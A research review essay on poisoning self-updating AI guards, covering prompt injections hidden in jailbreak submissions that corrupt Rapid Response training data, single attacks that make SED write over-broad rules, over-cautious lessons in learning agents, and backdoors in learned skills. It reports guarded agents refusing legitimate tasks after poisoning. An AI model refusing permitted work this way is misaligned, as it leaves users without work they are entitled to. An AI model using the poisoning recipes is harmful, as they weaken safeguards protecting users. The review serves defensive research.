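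The theorem assumes a worst-case attacker and a worst-case task. The attacker has unlimited computing power, knows the correct rule and the learner's internal state, and can choose each planted example freely. The learner must also succeed however the honest examples are distributed, including when the ambiguous ones are exactly as common as the attacker needs. A real attacker may therefore need much more than 4.8%.

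A poisoning rate below the limit does not guarantee safety either. Kearns and Li showed that a learner can succeed when the rate is below e/4, or 1.25% in this example, if it has enough examples and finds a rule that fits them almost as well as possible. But finding that rule may take an impractical amount of computation.

Random mistakes are much easier to cope with than deliberate poisoning. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) explains that, with enough data, many efficient learning methods can reach high accuracy as long as fewer than half of the labels are randomly wrong.

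Kearns and Li also found much stricter limits for a learner that sees only one kind of example, such as requests that should be blocked. If the correct rule is a combination of conditions on n yes-or-no features, the limit is below e/(n − 1), where e is the target error. With 11 features and a target error of 5%, the limit is below 0.5%. SED is in a similar position because it writes policies only from harmful episodes, although its language model already contains some information about what legitimate requests look like.

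### What carries over to written rules

Guard failures are rarely reported, so a few false reports can make up a large share of the total. Nelson and colleagues' attacker had to send about 100 messages to control 1% of the training set. Suppose a guard handles a million requests a month but learns only from the 20 reports of mistakes it receives. One false report is then 5% of its training data, which is above Kearns and Li's limit for a learner aiming for 5% error. The other requests don't dilute the false report because the guard doesn't learn from them.

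That comparison is only a warning. The theorem concerns a learner that must rely on its examples, whatever their distribution, so it does not strictly apply to a language model that writes rules. A language model has background knowledge of ordinary life, and might take into account that a letting agency needs to send people door codes. But it will also write a general rule from a single case. Noor and Jiang found that one real, correctly judged incident can be enough to produce an over-broad rule, so a low poisoning rate is not very reassuring.

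The dictionary attack probably would not work on a language model. It works on SpamBayes because SpamBayes scores words separately, whereas a language model reads the whole report and is unlikely to treat every word in it as dangerous. But a language model can still mistake an incidental detail for the cause of the harm, as the worm filters did and as the letting agency's guard did with door codes.

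A more accurate judge would not prevent that mistake, because Newsome and colleagues' worms were real worms and Nelson and colleagues' attack messages were real spam. Testing a proposed rule on legitimate requests is closer to what Nelson and colleagues did. Their focused attack suggests that such a test is weakest against a rule that blocks a kind of request missing from the test set.

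## Can a guard retrained on reported attacks be turned against its users?

When SpamBayes trained on incoming spam, spammers could choose the words it learned from. Attackers can similarly influence a guard that retrains on reported jailbreaks, because they write the jailbreaks. Rapid Response also uses a language model to write variants of each jailbreak, and attackers could try to manipulate that model too.

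### How Rapid Response works

Attackers have broken some jailbreak defenses within hours of release. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) proposed that companies expect some jailbreaks to work, watch for them and adapt quickly. They thought this would suit misuse that takes many exchanges with a model. It helps less if a single harmful answer can do serious damage, because the guard learns only after the first attack succeeds.

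The best of the five versions they tested has three steps:

1. The company finds a jailbreak that got past the guard, for example by checking the main model's answers afterward.
2. A language model summarizes the jailbreak's strategy and writes variants, which use the same style to ask for other harmful things.
3. The company fine-tunes the guard, meaning it trains the existing model further, on the jailbreak, its variants and ordinary harmless requests. It then adjusts the guard's threshold for blocking so that the overall refusal rate stays where it was.

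Peng and colleagues retrained Llama Guard 2 against six jailbreak strategies, using one successful example of each and 1,000 variants of it written by a model. Further attacks of the same kinds then succeeded 99.6% less often, and modified versions of them 93.6% less often.

When the guard trained on only the six original examples, about 12% of attacks still succeeded, compared with about 1.3% when it had all the variants. Which model wrote the variants mattered less than having them. Moving from the weakest model to the strongest lowered the attack success rate by about 40%, but a more capable model did not always do better.

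Peng and colleagues also warned that attackers who knew about the method might design attacks around its peculiarities, but left that problem to later research.

### What Anthropic has said about using it

Anthropic described its plans in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), published with Claude Opus 4. The company runs classifiers, its term for guards of this kind, on the model's inputs and outputs. At first they covered only biological weapons. Anthropic wrote that it would sort newly discovered jailbreaks by severity and apply rapid response techniques, aiming to strengthen the classifiers within days to weeks. It named model-written variants as one such technique and cited Peng and colleagues' paper.

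This supports Huang and colleagues' description of Rapid Response as part of Anthropic's safeguards, although the passage is a commitment about future jailbreaks and allows other methods. Anthropic added in its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) that it can often adjust the classifiers in 1 to 10 days. Anthropic chooses a response based partly on how it would affect legitimate users.

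Anthropic looks for new jailbreaks by monitoring conversations, paying outside firms to watch public forums and black markets, and offering $1,500 to $26,000 for jailbreaks that work across a whole field of dangerous questions. An attacker might therefore get a jailbreak into this process by using it, publishing it or submitting it for a reward.

Anthropic has since improved the classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a successor that needs less computation and refuses fewer harmless requests. The earlier research system had refused 0.38% of production traffic and needed 23% more computation, and the paper describes both as obstacles to deployment. In a later review of its safety policy, Anthropic judged that the wider set of safeguards had proved feasible. The 0.38% figure is useful for assessing poisoning attacks because it shows how few extra refusals a company may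 accept.

### How 18 submissions become 1% of the training data

In *Rapid Poison*, the attacker can only submit jailbreaks and cannot change the guard's harmless training examples or any of the labels. Each submission contains a prompt injection aimed at the model that writes the variants. If the injection works, that model returns harmless text chosen by the attacker, which the system adds to the training set as an example to block.

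Because the system collects only working jailbreaks, Huang and colleagues used a language model to check that their poisoned submissions still qualified. It rated 97% of them harmful, compared with 90% of ordinary jailbreaks from the same source. About 88% still pursued the original harmful goal, almost the same share as for the ordinary ones. A company therefore can't filter out poisoned submissions by checking whether they are genuine attacks.

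The researchers built their own version of Rapid Response, with Google's Gemini models writing the variants. They started with 900 jailbreaks, 300 from each of three methods, and let the attacker tamper with some of the 300 from one method. Gemini wrote 1,000 variants for each method. The researchers combined these 3,000 variants with 3,000 harmless requests from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, to make a training set of 6,000 examples. Each submitted jailbreak produced, on average,

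α = 1,000 / 300 ≈ 3.33

variants. To reach a poisoning rate of p in a training set of N examples, the attacker needs r poisoned submissions:

r = p × N / α = 0.01 × 6,000 / 3.33 = 18

The system uses each submission three or four times, so 18 submissions produce 54 to 72 training examples. The average of 60 is 1% of 6,000. The true rate is somewhat lower because the injection sometimes fails.

The variants give the attacker more examples, but in this experiment they do not increase the attacker's share. The attacker's 18 submissions are 2% of the 900 jailbreaks, and their 60 variants are 2% of the 3,000 variants, because honest submissions produce variants at the same rate. Adding the harmless requests halves the attacker's share to 1%.

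Multiplication helps the attacker much more when the company has seen only a few examples of a new attack, which is the situation Rapid Response was designed for. In Peng and colleagues' test, a single jailbreak produced 1,000 variants. If someone had poisoned that jailbreak and the injection had worked every time, one submission would have supplied about a sixth of the variants in the training set. Huang and colleagues write that one crafted input can expand into hundreds of poisoned examples, but in their own setup the number was three or four. Their claim fits Peng and colleagues' setup better.

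Getting those submissions into a system like Anthropic's could be hard. In a public test of earlier classifiers, 339 people got past the guard on the first of eight questions about chemical weapons, but only four got past it on all eight, and each needed at least 33 hours. Jailbreaks that work on one question are evidently much easier to find, but it is unclear whether Anthropic would consider them serious enough to retrain on, since it prioritizes jailbreaks that work broadly.

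### What the poisoned guards refused

Huang and colleagues tested these attacks mainly on Llama Guard 4, a 12-billion-parameter guard from Meta. Unless otherwise noted, the poisoning rate was 1%.

The first attacks targeted the format of a request. The researchers put questions from MMLU, a standard set of exam questions, into five formats: multiple choice, plain text, and JSON, HTML and YAML, which are common ways of structuring text for software. Guards poisoned against any format except plain text refused every harmless question in that format. Guards poisoned against plain text refused 90.5% of harmless plain-text questions. An unpoisoned guard refused almost nothing in any format.

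The results were similar on GPQA, a set of questions the attacker had not used, so the guards had apparently learned to block the format whatever the question was about. This could cut off a business whose software sends all its requests in JSON, even if people typing ordinary questions noticed nothing. Other formats were usually little affected, but the guard poisoned against multiple-choice questions also refused 21.8% of plain-text questions and 23.2% of those in YAML.

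Attacks on a subject were somewhat less reliable. The poisoned guards refused 98% of harmless questions about professional law, 96% about econometrics, 75% about international law, 73% about machine learning and 47% about high-school biology. They refused an average of 4.7% of questions on subjects the attacker had not targeted, but the rate was higher for some of these subjects. The econometrics attack, for instance, also affected other quantitative subjects.

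An attacker can also target a company by making the guard refuse requests that mention its product. One poisoned guard refused 98% of harmless requests that mentioned ChatGPT and 19% of those that mentioned Claude, a competing product. It refused less than 1% of ordinary WildChat requests. A cruder version of the attack refused as many ChatGPT requests but also 70% of the Claude requests.

The more precise version worked because the attacker took harmless text from WildChat, the same public collection that supplied the guard's harmless training examples. The guard's training data then contained similar conversations labeled both safe and unsafe, and the product's name was the only consistent difference between them. Keeping the harmless examples private might make such a narrow attack harder, though Huang and colleagues did not test this.

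Most of the effect depended on misleading the model that wrote the variants. When the researchers put product names into the jailbreaks without a prompt injection, the guards refused 6% to 9.5% of harmless requests that mentioned the targeted product, far below 98%. That rate would still be a serious problem for the product's owner.

The results for general requests are harder to interpret because the paper reports lower false refusal rates with five times as much poison, which should do at least as much damage. In the introduction, Huang and colleagues report that poisoning 1% of the training data produced false refusal rates of up to 88% on a broad range of harmless requests. The caption to their chart of these results gives 39–50% at a poisoning rate of 5%, compared with 0.8–3.2% for an unpoisoned guard.

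The 88% may come from an improved version of the attack and the 39–50% from the first version. The researchers found that their first method lost much of its effect at poisoning rates of 5% and below, so they chose the planted examples more carefully to cover a wider range of conversations. They write that this kept the attack effective at 1%. Alternatively, the 88% may have been measured at a higher poisoning rate, since the chart in Huang and colleagues' earlier workshop paper includes rates of up to 16.7%.

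The 39–50% figure is safer to rely on because the caption gives a specific poisoning rate for it. By the formula above, a 5% rate requires 90 poisoned submissions, a tenth of all the jailbreaks in the experiment. Causing general over-refusal may therefore take many more poisoned submissions than blocking one format or subject.

Broad refusal is also much easier to notice than refusal aimed at one company. Even a small sample of ordinary requests would reveal that a guard was refusing two out of five. But if one request in a thousand mentions the targeted company, refusing all of those requests raises the overall refusal rate by only 0.1 percentage points.

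The researchers trained each poisoned guard until it recognized at least 90% of the jailbreaks from all three methods in a separate validation set.

The study also made poisoned guards let harmful requests through, at rates of up to 96%.

### Screening submissions and replacing the variant writer

Huang and colleagues tested two defenses. In the first, a small Gemini model checked each submission for a prompt injection before the variant-writing step. It wrongly flagged 3.8% of clean jailbreaks and missed 10.3% of poisoned ones. It did worse against some versions of the attack, missing 24.1% of submissions that targeted coding requests and 18.5% of those that targeted multiple-choice questions.

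If the detector misses about a tenth of the poison, roughly 2 of the 18 submissions get through, and the poisoning rate falls to about 0.1%. The researchers measured only detection, so their test does not show what a guard would learn at that rate. At the average miss rate, an attacker could still get 18 submissions past the detector by sending about 175, although a sudden wave of flagged submissions should alert the company.

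The company must also decide what to do with submissions that the detector flags. The researchers asked the detector to identify the injected text so that they could cut it out and keep the jailbreak. In 35% of the correctly flagged cases, this removed the entire submission, and in 56% it left traces of the injection. Discarding the whole submission is safer, but then the guard does not learn to stop a jailbreak that works.

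The second defense replaced the model that writes the variants with Meta SecAlign 70B, a version of Llama trained to resist prompt injection. When the researchers ran the whole process again with the attack on professional law, the new model ignored the injected instructions, and the guard's false refusal rate on legal questions fell from 98% to 0%.

This test is the more informative of the two because the researchers retrained the guard and measured the outcome that matters to users. But they tried only one attack, using fixed instructions they had written by hand for other models. They warn that an attacker who adapted the instructions to the defense could do much better, and cite several papers that describe successful attacks on SecAlign and other injection defenses. They also expect automated attacks to find injections that work on any variant-writing model. They did not run such an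 attack, so the 0% shows only that SecAlign stops an attacker who does not adapt to it.

### Does a fast guard have to be easy to poison?

Huang and colleagues argue more broadly that a rapid response system cannot simultaneously adapt quickly to new threats, generalize well enough to keep the guard useful, and resist poisoned training data. In their view, current systems have favored speed and generalization.

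Huang and colleagues offer no proof of this, and none of their experiments measures how much of one property a system must give up to gain another. The SecAlign result is evidence against it, because replacing one model stopped the attack while the process stayed automatic. In the workshop paper, they wrote that this result suggested the vulnerability was "not inevitable" in all systems that retrain guards. The later version omits that remark.

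Using a model that resists injection could still make the guard less effective. Huang and colleagues think such a specialized model would probably write worse variants, and they do not report how well the SecAlign-trained guard caught new jailbreaks. Peng and colleagues' results give some reason to expect any loss to be modest. Their main experiments also used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to write the variants, and the number of variants mattered more than which model wrote them.

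People could also read some of the variants before training. If 60 of 3,000 are poisoned, a reviewer who reads 100 at random has about an 87% chance of seeing at least one. In the attacks on legitimate users, the planted text is ordinary and harmless, such as a question about contract law, so it should stand out in a list of jailbreaks. The attacker could plant text that looks more like a jailbreak, but the tests without prompt injection suggest that this would weaken the attack considerably.

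Reading 100 short texts would add little time to a process that takes days, but it would be much less reliable against a smaller attack. If only 6 of the 3,000 variants were poisoned, the reviewer would have about an 18% chance of seeing one.

A language model could instead check every variant and discard those that are not harmful. Huang and colleagues mention this option but worry that it would make the training data less varied or filter out some kinds of attack entirely. Jailbreaks often disguise their purpose, and the researchers' own judge missed 10% of the ordinary ones. Losing a random tenth of the variants would hardly matter, since a model can quickly write more. But if most of the lost variants were one well-disguised kind of jailbreak, the guard would get little training against the attacks that are hardest to recognize.

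## Can one observed attack make a guard refuse legitimate work?

To poison Rapid Response, attackers had to trick the model that wrote its training examples. SED, the defense that writes policies from harmful episodes, is vulnerable to a simpler attack. Noor and Jiang exposed it to one real attack, which its judge correctly labeled harmful. SED then wrote a rule that made the agent refuse honest users.

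### The experiment

Noor and Jiang used AgentDojo's Slack tasks, in which an agent reads messages and web content, invites people to a workspace and adds them to channels. They hid an instruction in content the agent would read, telling it to add an outsider to a private channel. The agent did so, and SED learned from the episode.

The correct rule would forbid the agent from changing a channel's membership on instructions from untrusted content. SED sometimes wrote a rule against all membership changes instead. Across ten runs, it proposed 25 rules after the attack. Fifteen applied only to instructions from untrusted sources, and the other ten were too broad. Le and colleagues' published prompt for SED already tells the rule-writing model to target a particular weakness and avoid broad categories, so asking for a specific rule is evidently not enough.

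The agent ran on Nemotron, an open model with 30 billion parameters, while DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash judged the episodes and wrote the rules. Noor and Jiang also changed the write gate, which decides whether an episode is stored. They report that SED's released code for AgentDojo stores an episode only if the benchmark's checker confirms that the attack worked. A company would have no such checker, so Noor and Jiang let SED's judge decide. Le and colleagues write that the judge made this decision in their tests too, so their paper and the released code may differ.

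The main experiment compared two versions of SED's memory. The clean version came from normal operation and included one ordinary prompt injection unrelated to membership. The poisoned version added the membership attack. The researchers froze each memory, then gave the agent five legitimate tasks that involved adding or inviting people and four unrelated Slack tasks. They ran each version ten times.

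### What the agent refused

With the clean memory, the agent completed all 50 membership tasks. With the poisoned memory, it completed 18, or 36%. In a second batch of ten poisoned runs, it completed 52%. Noor and Jiang attribute the gap between the batches to variation in the model's output, which occurred even at the setting meant to minimize randomness.

The 95% confidence intervals are 24–50% for the first batch and 38–65% for the second. These intervals treat the 50 attempts in each batch as independent, but the five tasks in each run shared one memory, so the true uncertainty is probably larger. The more reliable finding is that the agent failed at least one legitimate membership task in all 20 poisoned runs and in none of the 10 clean runs.

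The damage was confined to membership tasks, and the agent still completed every unrelated task. The original injection failed in all 60 attempts, although it had worked in all six attempts against an agent with no memory. A test that replayed that injection, even alongside a few unrelated tasks, would therefore miss this availability attack. The attack did not make SED more permissive, and five more direct attempts to corrupt its judge, rules or memory also failed.

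The result is hard to reconcile with a finding by Le and colleagues, whose agent completed 87 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks with or without SED when there was no attack. Refusing five tasks it could otherwise complete would have lowered its success rate by about five percentage points. Their agent ran on a different model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which may have applied broad rules more sensibly. SED may also have written narrower rules in their test, or the agent may have done the ordinary tasks before SED had learned much.

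### Why the rule stays in memory

One poisoned episode was enough to make the guard refuse legitimate work. When Noor and Jiang added more, the membership rule did not become any broader. SED learns only from harmful episodes, so even a hundred honest invitations leave nothing in its memory to counter one malicious invitation.

SED never deleted the rule as it kept running on ordinary tasks. The agent's success rate on membership tasks rose to roughly 60–65%, but requests to add several people at once remained a problem. It is unclear how much of this was a real recovery, because the two main batches had started at 36% and 52%, and 60–65% is not far above 52%.

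SED's design makes this kind of mistake hard to detect. Its judge looks for harm, and an agent that refuses to add a colleague to a channel has done nothing harmful, so the refusal leaves no record. SED also has no way to learn from a user's complaint about the refusal. It does revise rules with a low success rate, but if it counts every episode that ends without harm as a success, a rule that blocks legitimate requests will have a high success rate.

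### Which agents are vulnerable

The attack can start only if the agent obeys the hidden instruction. Before choosing which agents to poison, Noor and Jiang tested how often each one obeyed without a defense. One instruction was to add a Slack user, and the other was to add a payee to a bank account.

| Model | Obeyed the Slack instruction | Obeyed the banking instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron | 7 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
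| gpt-oss-120b | 7 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Kimi K3 | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | No figure reported | 0 of 16, in a separate test |

The attack therefore could not start against GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 or DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, and an agent that reliably resists prompt injection would be safe from it.

These tests are too small to show that the three models are reliable in that sense. A model that obeyed one instruction in five would still have about a 3% chance of resisting all 16. The type of attack also matters. On the DTap benchmark, Le and colleagues found that hidden instructions succeeded against Kimi K3 in 26–41% of cases and against GLM-5.2, an earlier version of GLM-5.3, in 32–50%. An attacker needs only one success, and one who had a 26% chance on each attempt would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts.

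Such an attack is less likely to succeed as SED learns. With SED and an extra check on tool calls, the DTap attacks on those two models succeeded in only 2–10% of cases. An attacker's best time to poison SED is therefore probably soon after a company installs it with an empty memory. Later, the attacker would do better to choose an action that no existing rule covers.

Noor and Jiang repeated the poisoning experiment on gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. After the attack, the agent completed 44% of legitimate membership tasks, down from 100%. They call the effect weaker and more variable than on Nemotron because SED sometimes wrote a narrow rule and sometimes a broad one. But the 44% average lies between Nemotron's two results, so it does not show a weaker effect.

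It is also unclear how many attempts the 44% is based on. The researchers counted only two tasks, because gpt-oss-120b could not reliably do the others even without SED. Two tasks over ten runs make 20 attempts, which cannot produce a 44% success rate. The replication is good evidence that the problem is not unique to Nemotron, but the exact percentage deserves little weight.

### How far the result extends

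The experiment covered one defense, one kind of action and five legitimate tasks. Before calculating the reported figures, Noor and Jiang dropped two other AgentDojo tasks because the software that scored them gave unstable results. They used the same model throughout to judge episodes and write rules, and another model might write better or worse ones.

Channel membership may be an especially easy target because the malicious and legitimate actions both add a person to a channel and differ only in who asked. The same is true of sending money or sharing a file. If an attack makes an agent do something no honest user would request, such as deleting all of a company's backups, the guard would probably learn a rule that blocks little legitimate work.

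Guards that store exceptions alongside their rules may be harder to poison in this way. Giving SED a similar harmless example, as Membrane does, reduced the refusals, and so did testing each new rule before storing it, but neither eliminated them.

Other guards that learn only from attacks could have the same weakness. In Choi and colleagues' tests on AgentHarm, such guards refused 28–53% of harmless tasks even though nobody had poisoned their memories, compared with 7–14% for Membrane. But fixed guards refused 73–85%, so what the guards had learned can't fully explain their high refusal rates.

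### When the judge makes the mistake

SED can also learn a bad rule without an attacker, as it did in Le and colleagues' tests on AgentHarm. Noor and Jiang call this self-poisoning. In their tests, SED's judge sometimes labeled legitimate behavior harmful when it involved something sensitive. Examples include adding an internal colleague, summarizing a restricted channel for someone with permission to read it, and making a routine change to a record.

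The researchers did not measure how often this happens. They saw it in scenarios they had designed for the purpose, and occasionally with ordinary invitations while testing how long the poisoned rule lasted.

The rate matters because most of an agent's work is harmless, so even a small error rate can produce many false alarms. Suppose a judge catches a share r of harmful episodes and mislabels a share f of harmless ones, and a share b of all episodes is harmful. The share of its alarms that are correct is then

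r·b / (r·b + f·(1 − b))

*StepShield* (2026), a study of monitors for misbehaving agents, tested a language-model judge that caught 95.4% of harmful episodes and wrongly flagged 5.6% of harmless ones. In its test set, 8.1% of episodes were harmful, and about 60% of the judge's alarms were correct. If only 1% of episodes were harmful, about 15% of its alarms would be correct, and about 85% of the episodes it let into the memory would be harmless.

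SED's judge may be more or less accurate than that one, but an error does more harm at a write gate than in an ordinary monitor. A false alarm in a monitor interrupts one task, whereas a false alarm in SED can lead to a rule that blocks similar tasks for weeks. An attacker could exploit this without any prompt injection, by giving the agent legitimate tasks that look suspicious. This would work even on agents that resist hidden instructions, provided that the attacker and the intended victims use the same agent. Noor and Jiang did not test this attack.

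### Over-cautious lessons in other agents

Agents that learn to do their work better can make the same kind of mistake as defenses that learn to block attacks. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) attacked agents that review past tasks and write lessons for themselves (*OEP*). The attacker has only an ordinary user's access and submits ten cases. Eight describe a normal approach that ended badly, and two describe an unusual approach that worked. The unusual approach suits the case described but fails on most ordinary problems.

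In one example, the agent under attack read cases in which an agent booked trips without checking the weather and the travelers ran into a hurricane and a blizzard. It wrote a rule to check the forecast before booking any travel, and then checked the weather before booking a flight to an indoor business meeting. Wang and colleagues describe such cases as correct, but that description fits only the recommended approach, since the disasters are invented.

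The attack was tested on math questions, medical exam questions and tasks that required software tools. A simple agent running on GPT-4o answered 91.43% of the math questions correctly after ordinary learning and 40.29% after the attack. Its score on medical questions fell from 87.14% to 42.86%. On tool tasks, its accuracy fell from 98.25% to 86.84%, and the average number of steps rose from 1.18 to 2.87, which makes the agent slower and more expensive to run.

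The full attack, which included imagined disasters, caused errors on 59.14% of the math questions, compared with 14.57% when the researchers left the disasters out. The error rate was also lower, at 47.14%, when the agent saw the cases without summarizing them into a rule. The researchers may have encouraged sweeping rules by asking the agent to state the most important principle for avoiding similar failures.

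After 50 ordinary requests, the attack still caused unnecessary steps in 72% of tool tasks. Using a language model to screen requests and memories for harmful or illogical content reduced the attack's success on math questions only to 40.29%, even though the model's instructions warned against special cases presented as general rules. Having the agent look for more varied examples before writing a lesson reduced the figure to 37.43%, and having several agents debate the lesson reduced it to 28.86%.

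Unlike the attack on SED, this one does not depend on prompt injection, so an agent that ignores hidden instructions may still be vulnerable. In Wang and colleagues' tests, stronger models were often easier to mislead. On math, the attack succeeded 59.14% of the time with GPT-4o and 30.57% with the smaller GPT-4o-mini. The researchers suggest that stronger models follow the lessons in their memory more faithfully.

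However, the attacker needs much more influence over what the agent learns from. The attack worked best when the agent reviewed only the attacker's cases, and it had little effect when those cases were a small share of the total. Ordinary work therefore dilutes this attack, but SED discards the ordinary work that could dilute an attack on its rules.

Agents also draw overly broad lessons when nobody is trying to mislead them. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them*, had agents learn only from failed attempts at tasks such as online shopping and customer service, with no feedback on what had gone wrong. The researchers read the lessons and found that 19.5% to 35.1% of updates dropped a condition or expressed unjustified certainty, depending on the model, the task and the way the agent stored its lessons. One agent,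 for example, turned advice to go back before starting a new search into a rule to always go back from a results page.

Correct lessons did not help much either. When Zhao and colleagues kept only the lessons they had checked by hand, the agents still did no better on new tasks than agents with no lessons in four of five setups. Learning from successful attempts helped considerably more. SED's judge gives it a better account of each failure than these agents had, but SED also learns only from failures.

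## Can planted text make a guard more permissive?

The membership attack made SED too strict. Noor and Jiang also tried five more direct attacks, which they classify as integrity attacks, and all five failed.

### Five failed attacks on SED

Three of the attacks targeted the policy memory:

- **Stored instructions.** The researchers tried to get their own instructions into a policy, where the agent would read them again during later tasks. The rule-writing model turned the episode into a defensive rule and did not copy the instructions.
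- **Memory dilution.** They added extra memories to push a useful rule out of the agent's prompt. SED picks rules by their relevance to the request, whatever their age, and the useful rule stayed near the top of the ranking.
- **Organizer manipulation.** They added related policies, hoping that the organizer would generalize them into an unsafe rule. It kept the protective rule or strengthened it.

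Dilution is difficult partly because SED writes policies only from harmful episodes. To displace a useful policy from the three that SED retrieves, an attacker needs three others that match the request more closely, and those would probably warn against much the same thing.

The other two attacks targeted the judge. In one, the researchers planted false evidence of harm in the output of the agent's tools, in formats such as audit logs and system notices. This evidence did not mislead the judge in any of 10 cases, and the judge still detected real harmful actions. Noor and Jiang conclude that it relies on what the agent did and ignores unsupported claims in the material the agent read. In the other attack, they split a harmful outcome into steps that each looked innocent. The judge detected the combined harm in all three cases.

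Neither attack on the judge would have taught SED to permit anything. If the false evidence had worked, SED would have treated a harmless episode as an attack and probably written another prohibition. If the judge had missed the split attack, SED would have learned nothing from it and stayed as permissive as before.

These tests are also small. A judge fooled by false evidence one time in four would still have about a 6% chance of passing all 10 tests. A judge that missed half of all split attacks would have a 12.5% chance of catching three in a row. Noor and Jiang give no counts for the three attacks on the memory.

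The choice of model may explain some of the failures. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the judge and rule writer, was one of the models that resisted planted instructions when used as an agent. A company that used Nemotron as both agent and judge would be relying on a model that nearly always followed such instructions.

### Poisoning Membrane

Membrane is a more revealing test because its cells also describe requests to allow. Choi and colleagues built a clean memory from 80 harmful HarmBench behaviors and their harmless counterparts, then added poison at rates of 10% and 20%. The poison presented harmless requests as harmful in one test, to make the guard refuse them, and harmful requests as harmless in the other, to make it accept them.

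They ran each test with two kinds of attacker. One controls the feedback that Membrane learns from but cannot see inside the system, so the poison has to pass through the planner, the writer and the validation code. The other knows the cell format and writes cells directly into the store.

| Attacker's access | Poisoning rate | False refusals, poison meant to cause refusals | Attack success, poison meant to let attacks through | False refusals, poison meant to let attacks through |
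|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean memory) | 0% | 10.8% | 2.1% | 5.0% |
| Feedback only | 10% | 10.8% | 2.1% | 4.2% |
| Feedback only | 20% | 15.4% | 2.5% | 9.2% |
| Direct writing | 10% | 22.1% | 1.2% | 5.8% |
| Direct writing | 20% | 32.1% | 2.1% | 7.5% |

The attack success rate never exceeded 2.5%, even when the attacker could write to the store. All the rates in the table are consistent with a test of 240 requests of each kind. If so, the rise from 2.1% to 2.5% was one extra successful attack.

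The feedback attacker's effect on false refusals is also uncertain. On the same assumption, the rise from 10.8% to 15.4% was 11 extra refusals, which could be due to chance. The direct writer caused 51 extra refusals at a poisoning rate of 20%, far too many to plausibly be due to chance.

That attacker had full authority, meaning the search treated planted cells like any others. Choi and colleagues could undo the damage by giving unvetted cells less weight.

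### Why refusals are easier to plant

One explanation is that these guards mostly learn prohibitions. An attacker who causes an incident gives SED a reason to forbid something. The failed attack on the organizer fits this, because generalizing several prohibitions is likely to produce a broader one. Le and colleagues acknowledge that SED could accumulate overly restrictive rules.

Membrane can learn exceptions, but the writer must include at least one condition for blocking in every new cell, and it is instructed to write nothing for a purely harmless request. A cell planted to excuse a harmful request therefore also gives the guard a new reason to refuse something. This may be why poison meant to let attacks through raised false refusals from 5.0% to 9.2%, although the increase is small enough to be due to chance.

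Another explanation is that the rule-writing model abstracts from an episode instead of copying its text. Noor and Jiang explain the disappearance of their stored instructions this way. But this cannot explain why Membrane resisted the direct writer, who bypassed the rule-writing model. Abstraction also caused the problem in the membership attack.

A company also can't assume that a model will always abstract from the text it reads rather than copy it. In the attacks on Rapid Response, the model that wrote the variants reproduced the attacker's text, and some of the poisoned guards let harmful requests through. The asymmetry between refusals and permissions therefore doesn't hold for every self-updating guard.

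Choi and colleagues offer a third explanation, that Membrane's guard treats retrieved cells as background information and makes its own decision. But planted prohibitions had the same status as planted permissions and still roughly tripled the false refusal rate. The guard did not receive many more prohibitions than permissions, either. At a poisoning rate of 20%, the direct writer's cells had a retrieval rate of 9.2% when meant to cause refusals and 6.7% when meant to let attacks through. The retrieval critic removed about 44% of these cells in both tests.

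A more likely reason is that the guard reads several cells together. During an attack, it can still retrieve genuine cells that describe the attack along with the planted permission, and one good reason to refuse may be enough. But the memory may contain nothing that contradicts a planted prohibition when the request is harmless. The results fit this explanation, but the researchers did not test it separately.

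The guard's own judgment would have offered little protection. In another experiment on HarmBench, the guard let through 52.8% of attacks when it had no memory, compared with 11.2% when it used the complete system. An attacker who removed or weakened the genuine cells could therefore do far more damage than one who only added bad ones.

False feedback might make the guard more permissive by getting Membrane's planner to delete genuine cells or widen their exceptions. Choi and colleagues report how often the guard retrieved poisoned cells, but not how many genuine cells the planner deleted or changed. The attack success rate barely changed in their test, which suggests that the guard lost little useful protection.

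### Attackers the tests left out

Choi and colleagues explicitly exclude an attacker who knows the guard's prompt and can write cells that exploit how it permits requests. This attacker could matter most when Membrane protects an agent, because a cell can then include a safe-action condition. Such a condition is much closer to an override than to background information, since the guard is instructed to allow any request that clearly matches it, even if the request otherwise looks unsafe.

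The poisoning tests used HarmBench, where the safe-action condition is switched off, so they do not show whether planted cells could make Membrane permit an agent's harmful actions.

The attacks in the poisoning tests also seem to have been fairly easy to recognize. The clean guard let through only 2.1% of them, compared with 22.3% of the persuasive PAP attacks and 20.5% of the AutoDAN-Turbo attacks in the main HarmBench tests. A planted permission is most likely to change the outcome when the guard's decision is already close, and the poisoning tests probably included few such cases.

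Chang and colleagues tested GuardrailAgent, which keeps a library of known jailbreaks, against two attacks designed to target it. One added a prompt injection to each jailbreak to make the guard's answer uncertain, but this never worked reliably. The other reworded jailbreaks to make them less similar to the stored ones. More of the reworded jailbreaks got past the library search, but the guard's overall detection rate improved, perhaps because the rewording made them look suspicious in other ways. Both attacks tried to evade what the guard had already learned, without planting anything in its library.

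Planted text can also make a guard more permissive without teaching it a bad rule. *Safeguarding LLM Agents against Long-Horizon Threats via Shadow Memory* (2026) describes a guard with two parts, a memory manager that keeps security notes and a judge that uses them to approve or reject the agent's actions. In a version without reinforcement learning, ordinary prompt injections succeeded 8.9% of the time, as did injections aimed at the memory manager. The success rate rose to 21.4% for injections aimed at the judge and 23.2% for those aimed at both parts. Testing this guard only for memory poisoning would therefore have missed how much more often an attacker could persuade the judge to approve an action.

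### Attacks on agents' learned skills

Some agents learn skills, which are written procedures for a kind of task. In *Query-Only Backdoor Attacks on Self-Evolving Skills via Trajectory Poisoning*, Luo, Wang and Shu (2026) planted a backdoor in such skills using only an ordinary user's access. The backdoor was meant to make the agent take an extra action, alongside its normal work, whenever a request had a particular feature. The attacker submitted requests that made the agent behave this way, and the learning system turned records of those tasks into a skill.

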